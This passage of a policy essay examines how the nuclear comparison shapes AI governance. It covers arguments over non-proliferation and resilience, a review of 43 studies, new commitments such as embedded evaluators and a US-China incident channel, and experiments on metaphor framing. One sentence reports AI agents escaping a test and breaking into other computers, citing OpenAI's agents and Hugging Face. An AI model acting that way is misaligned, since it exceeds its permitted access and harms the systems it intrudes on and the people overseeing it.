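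Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that non-proliferation creates new weaknesses. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will rely on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will affect every product that uses it. In the 2000s many computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A country that depended on keeping models scarce would also be badly prepared if somebody leaked one. In their later essay, they warn that the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks", which is the levee effect again. The comparison is fair if governments restrict AI and neglect other defences, but they could restrict AI and maintain those defences as well.

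That essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it targets harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They say it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs material that is hard to obtain. They fear that without a similar bottleneck for AI, governments would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open models and then on what researchers may publish.

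Their evidence for resilience comes mainly from computer security. After the early internet worms, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and released fixes faster. Governments didn't respond by restricting computers. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding some kinds of flaw. Attackers could download the same tools, but defenders still gained a great deal from them.

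This record is encouraging for large software companies, which can test their own products and send repairs to millions of customers. It is less encouraging for a hospital with old equipment and two computer technicians. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that American governments have been bad at the patient work resilience requires. This creates a difficulty for their argument. If open models are only a few months behind, restrictions can't last long, but a hospital can't replace its equipment in a few months either. A shorter delay makes resilience more urgent and leaves less time to build it, so even a short restriction becomes more valuable if someone uses the time to improve defenses.

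They also concede that the slow adoption of AI, which makes them calm about jobs, doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can use AI without having to retrain colleagues. Their case on attacks depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. That may not hold in every industry, so governments would have to check each one.

Resilience also appeals to people who mainly want to win the competition with China. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes it a core part of a competitive national strategy. A government can therefore adopt resilience without first deciding whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or electricity.

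### What 43 studies use the comparison for

These disputes are mostly about how closely AI resembles nuclear technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz instead asked what researchers use the comparison for. She searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, combining "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the reference lists of the works she selected.

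Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out those that discussed the analogy without examining nuclear history or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to military AI. This left 43 works, which she sorted into four areas.

| Area | What researchers study | An example of what they conclude |
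|---|---|---|
| Early development | The years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control | Secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs |
| International security | Arms races, deterrence and rivalry | Extra work on safety can raise the risk if it leads developers to release less mature systems sooner |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | A treaty is easier to verify if inspectors can tell permitted systems from forbidden ones |
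| Domestic safety | Nuclear power regulation, often alongside aviation and medicine | Companies should decide beforehand which events they must report |

The security studies are more careful about the word "race" than politicians tend to be, and most avoid calling the whole competition over AI an "arms race" because AI isn't a specific weapon. Some draw on other contests, such as the American-Soviet space race, which Barnhart uses to show how much governments will spend for prestige. Jeffrey Ding studied cases in which the United States did or didn't share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex technologies requires more trust, because explaining them reveals sensitive information. American and Chinese companies may therefore be reluctant to share their best AI safety methods with each other.

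The studies of institutions express the most doubt about copying. Many discuss the IAEA, but most stress its limits, and several favor combining parts of different bodies. The studies of domestic safety express the most optimism.

Hatz's main conclusion is that researchers use the nuclear comparison in at least three ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, to describe how AI differs. They draw warnings from it, including examples of policies that worked for uranium but probably wouldn't work for software. They also use it to make ambitious ideas respectable, because serious people once proposed that the United Nations should own the world's uranium mines.

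This is a useful correction to critics who think that listing differences refutes a proposal. But the warnings still rely on another kind of similarity. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, is a lesson for AI only if governments today would react to an unequal offer as the Soviet Union did. They probably would, but that claim still needs evidence. Hatz herself says that these uses benefit from some common ground. The third use proves least, since a plan that people once took seriously might still not have worked.

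She left out critics who dismissed the comparison without studying it in depth, because she wanted works that drew lessons from nuclear history. The review's 43 works therefore show how researchers who find the analogy useful apply it, but not how many experts think it is a good one.

Hatz noticed that the earlier works often studied the 1940s, when scientists first warned about the bomb, while more recent ones often study the later period of treaties and regulation. She suggests that which part of nuclear history is most relevant may change faster than researchers can publish.

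### Evaluators, auditors and a hotline

In September 2026 AI companies and governments made several promises that have nuclear counterparts, though nuclear history may not have inspired them. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

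These embedded evaluators resemble the inspectors who work at American nuclear plants. But bank supervisors also keep examiners inside large banks, so the resemblance doesn't show where the idea came from. More importantly, a nuclear inspector is there by law and works for an agency that can close the plant, while an evaluator who relies on a company's promise may have to leave if the company withdraws it. Amodei's other two steps are closer to arms control, and no company can take them alone.

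On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, which also deals with breaches of nuclear safeguards. The briefing created no obligations, and the United States and China could each veto any binding rules on AI.

Two days later, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced further talks with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave each government a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, though it didn't remove any warheads. A channel for AI could do the same if one country's agents escaped from a test and broke into the other country's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would reduce one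 of the dangers Arnold describes, even if the two governments agreed on nothing else.

The White House accord of 29 September has more signatories but is weaker, because the government can't enforce it. Six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The promise of an auditor is the most specific, because outsiders can check whether a company has let the auditor in. None of these promises limits how many chips a country may have or forbids it to attempt a recursion, the limits that the uranium and deterrence comparisons were meant to support.

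## What is known about the effect on opinion and policy

A government or company may adopt an AI policy that resembles a nuclear one without having been persuaded by the comparison. Psychologists can at least test whether comparisons change ordinary people's opinions by giving two groups the same facts in different words, and the best-known test of this kind is about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

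In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. People wanted to capture the beast and then kill or cage it. They wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading, for example with a vaccine and better hygiene. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then tested whether describing crime as a beast or a virus would make people apply the same remedies to it.

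In the first experiment, 485 students in California read a short report about crime in Addison, a fictional city. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the other as a virus infecting it. In both, crimes had risen from 46,177 to more than 55,000 in three years, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police or harsher sentences) and reform (such as better schools or a stronger economy).

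Among students whose answers favoured one or the other, 74% of those who read about a beast suggested enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that influenced them most, while most pointed to the statistics.

Later experiments, with people recruited online, suggested how this might work. When the opening sentence used the word "beast", 71% of people suggested enforcement, compared with 54% when that one word was changed to "virus". But the words had no effect when people only gave a synonym for one of them before reading a report without the metaphor. When the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, it also had no effect on which aspects of the problem people wanted to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor influences readers by giving them a way to interpret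 the facts that follow it. That is plausible, but the last-sentence experiment had only 172 usable answers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The 2011 experiments had no neutral version of the report, so nobody could tell whether "beast" had raised support for enforcement or "virus" had lowered it. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that began "Crime is a problem". The report in which only the word "beast" or "virus" changed also contained phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that could extend either metaphor, so they wrote versions without those phrases.

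Four experiments used the method of *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), in which participants rank five measures against crime. The first had 253 participants in the Netherlands, and the other three had 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of them. The first three could have missed a small effect, but the last had at least an 80% chance of detecting one.

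Reading about crime seemed to shift people toward enforcement, whatever the wording. In the first two experiments, people also ranked the measures before they read the report. Steen and colleagues scored each person's top two choices from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Part of this rise may come from a change in the question, because people first chose measures for ten large cities in their country and then for one city where crime was rising fast.

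In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) attributed the disagreement to the classification of one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, but people now saw it as reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to rate it from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), the average was 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014. They reclassified it and combined the largest of the Steen experiments with a new one of their own. In the combined results, 34.0% of people chose an enforcement measure first after reading "beast", and 29.6% after reading "virus".

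Under the old classification, their analysis of the same combined data gave the opposite result, and "virus" appeared to make people favour enforcement. The result is weak evidence because it reverses when one answer is moved to another category, although the researchers had a good reason to move it. Their other new experiment, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education, is more convincing because it left that answer out. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read "beast" and 53.4% of those who read "virus".

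That difference of 7.6 percentage points is less than half the 18 points in the first experiment. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky said that a metaphor could divide people more than party politics does. But in the 2015 experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a difference almost three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

### How large the effect is

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants. It included only studies that compared a metaphorical message with a plain one, which excluded the 2011 experiments. On average, the metaphor moved people 0.11 standard deviations in the direction it suggested. If half the readers of a plain message supported a policy, an effect of this size would raise that share to about 54%,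 assuming support follows a bell curve.

Metaphorical wording alone, such as "under fire" and "casualties" in a report on the euro crisis, had an even smaller effect of 0.04, which would raise the share from 50% to just under 52%. When a metaphorical idea shaped the whole message, as when a journalist covers an election as a contest of strategy, the effect was 0.22, enough to raise the share to about 59%.

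Some of the larger effect may come from differences in information, because an article about candidates' strategies contains different information from one about their policies. The larger figure may therefore not be a better guide to the nuclear comparison, even though that comparison often comes as a long argument about treaties and inspectors. Brugman and colleagues also found a smaller effect, 0.11, when messages of this kind dealt with science or education. They found signs that studies with larger effects were more likely to be published in a journal, so the true averages may be a little lower.

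Most experiments also show each person only one metaphor. In public debate, people may hear AI compared to a bomb and to electricity on the same day. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) found that people who heard two opposing frames tended to rely on their own values. But a comparison that people hear for years might influence them more than one they read once.

### The public's own metaphors for AI

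The comparisons experts use may not be the ones other people have in mind. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 12,933 Americans complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and matched them closely to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing unsuitable answers, they had about 11,800 metaphors. They grouped these by meaning using software, then merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors.

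| Metaphor | Share of answers | An example of what people compared AI to |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator or a car engine |
| Brain | 10% | An external brain that helps solve problems |
| Search engine | 9% | Google, but with a direct answer |
| Assistant | 8% | A personal assistant who sometimes makes mistakes |
| Robot | 8% | The Terminator |
| Thief | 0.5% | Someone who traces another person's art |

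None of the 20 groups is about nuclear technology, rivers or disease. The closest to a river is probably the ocean, which some people used to convey that AI is largely unexplored. But people were asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which may have discouraged answers about how dangerous it is. Someone who thinks AI needs inspections like those for plutonium might still say that it works like a search engine.

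Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI seem. For "AI is a teacher", for example, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" in the same sentence. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period, as more people compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant and fewer to a computer or search engine. The metaphors' scores for warmth, meaning how friendly and caring they made AI seem, rose by 41%, while their scores for competence fell by 8%.

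People who chose metaphors that suggested warmth or competence tended to trust AI more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Frequency of AI use, age, gender, ethnicity and survey date together explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and warmth, competence and human-likeness explained another 6%.

These figures don't show that metaphors create trust, since someone who has had good results from a chatbot may both trust it and call it a friend. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't separate cause from effect, because they surveyed different people each month and never assigned anyone a metaphor.

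### Experiments on writing about AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI, assigned them differently worded texts of seven or eight pages, and then asked again. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The study had 815 participants after the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test.

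The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views. A separate group of 97 people read three articles about the dangers of AI, and their views changed substantially. The articles included a claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. But nobody read the articles without that comparison, so the change may have come entirely from the rest of the text. As in the Dutch and American crime experiments, the subject of the text seems to have mattered more than the choice of words.

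The study by Hou and colleagues was too small to rule out effects like those in the meta-analysis. A simple comparison needs about 1,300 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, and about 9,800 for an effect of 0.04. The study had about 360 for each kind of wording. Asking people before and after they read makes a study more sensitive than a simple comparison, but the researchers accept that there could still be small effects they did not detect, and that these could add up over time.

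They also didn't ask about support for regulation. Their questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work, and whether it is good for society. Someone could become more worried about losing control of AI and still oppose a new agency to regulate it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures support for regulation but does not vary a metaphor. Participants chose between two proposals that could differ in purpose (safety or innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and in whether the rules would be national or international. A search of one large archive of research papers found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied a metaphor for AI and measured support for regulating it.

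Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same AI risk to three groups, comparing it to nuclear weapons for one, comparing it to a flood for another and giving the third no comparison. They could then ask all three groups which of the same set of proposals they support. If the nuclear comparison works as its supporters hope, it should increase support for international inspection more than support for, say, backup systems in hospitals. An equal rise in support for every proposal would suggest that the comparison had only frightened people.

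### Von der Leyen's speech

Politicians may respond to a comparison even if the public hardly does. On 13 September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in her annual speech to the European Parliament. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite this as a sign that the idea of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy decisions.

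The rest of her speech makes this doubtful. She proposed international oversight by a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research and has no inspectors. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act for binding rules. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, more than two years before the statement. Members of the European Parliament had since added rules for the large models behind chatbots, but two of its committees approved these on 11 May 2023, 19 days before the statement appeared. She also offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers, which would speed up AI development.

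So the quotation may have given the risk of extinction more official attention, the third of the five stages at which Maas thinks metaphors matter. It didn't lead her to propose a nuclear institution, and the statement hadn't asked for one.

Bareis and colleagues give a stronger example, the California bill SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for some AI models and made companies liable for certain harms. They say the Center for AI Safety helped to draft it. Helping to draft a bill is a much closer connection to policy than being quoted, but it shows the influence of an organisation with lawyers and allies rather than the influence of an analogy. The governor also vetoed the bill in 2024. Bareis and colleagues include Marc Andreessen among the people who helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen thinks the danger lies in slowing AI down,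 so people can draw attention to a risk while wanting the opposite policy from those who warn about it.

### What became of the nuclear proposals

The clearest sign that the nuclear comparison has changed policy would be an institution modelled on a nuclear one. Supporters of the comparison have proposed three main kinds: an international inspectorate like the IAEA, an agency that licenses AI systems as the American nuclear regulator licenses reactors, and a joint laboratory like CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that European countries founded in 1954 for nuclear research without military aims. Altman proposed a licensing agency in the same Senate testimony in which he cited the IAEA.

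| Proposal | What it would do | What existed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | Inspect the largest AI projects and restrict unsafe ones | No such body. A United Nations scientific panel, created in 2025, assesses evidence but can't inspect a company |
| Licensing agency | Decide whether a developer may build or release a powerful model | None in the United States. The EU requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, but not to get a licence. China requires a security assessment before many chatbots reach the public |
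| Joint laboratory | Let countries develop advanced AI together | No international laboratory for frontier models. The EU plans large shared computing centres |

China comes closest to licensing AI, but the nuclear comparison is unlikely to be the reason. The Chinese government published draft rules in April 2023, a month before Altman's testimony, and they dealt largely with what chatbots were allowed to say. It already approves what people publish, so it didn't need the example of nuclear regulation to think of licensing AI.

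The link to a nuclear model is stronger for the European computing centres. When von der Leyen announced €20 billion for them in February 2025, the Commission described the project as "akin to a CERN for AI". That description is more specific than her 2023 speech because it names an institution to copy. But CERN's member countries share machines to study physics and publish the results, while the centres are meant to help European companies compete. Some people who want a joint laboratory for safety reasons hope it would replace competition, but the Commission adopted CERN's name and its idea of shared equipment without that aim.

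The lack of an inspectorate doesn't prove that the nuclear comparison has failed. Only three years had passed since OpenAI proposed one, and the IAEA took much longer to set up. The comparison may also have made officials more willing to discuss inspections, an effect that wouldn't appear in a table of institutions.

### What evidence of influence would look like

A politician who quotes a comparison in a speech may have been persuaded by it or, like the American military with "cyberspace", may already have wanted the policy, and the speech alone doesn't show which.

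Private records are better evidence than public statements, because officials have less reason to perform when they talk to each other. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews to study American decisions on Vietnam in 1965. He found that officials used the Korean War as an analogy in private as well as in public. China had entered that war when American troops advanced towards its border, and Khong argued that this memory helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual bombing over heavier attacks. A general wish to resist communism would not explain that choice nearly as well.

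Researchers could look for the same things in AI policy. Suppose the first draft of a treaty only asked companies to publish safety reports, but after officials heard from former IAEA inspectors, the next draft required countries to declare their chips and account for missing ones. Minutes showing that the inspectors' testimony prompted the change would be good evidence that the comparison with nuclear energy mattered. The evidence would be stronger if a similar committee that hadn't heard from the inspectors kept to safety reports. Governments often keep such records closed for decades, so researchers may have to rely on interviews for now.

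A different analogy may have influenced policy in California. After vetoing SB 1047, the governor asked a group of experts for advice. They produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which used the history of tobacco and oil companies to argue for transparency. In September 2025, the governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law refers to the group's recommendations, but the experts had other reasons to recommend transparency and might have done so without the analogy.

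The known uses of the river and autoimmune comparisons are in books, essays, and blog and forum posts. It is not known whether any government document on AI relies on either. Flood language is common in other areas of politics. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of a "refugee flood", which makes border fences seem as natural a response as dams. Comparing AI to a river could likewise lead readers to favour barriers, even if the writer preferred channels.

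The autoimmune comparison may influence people less, because they need to know how doctors treat the disease. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to match policies to the metaphors "virus" and "beast", even "virus" suggested a less definite set of remedies than "beast", perhaps because people also talk about fighting a virus. Someone who hears that AI has an autoimmune disease might also want to fight the disease, although the comparison is meant to recommend restraining the defence.
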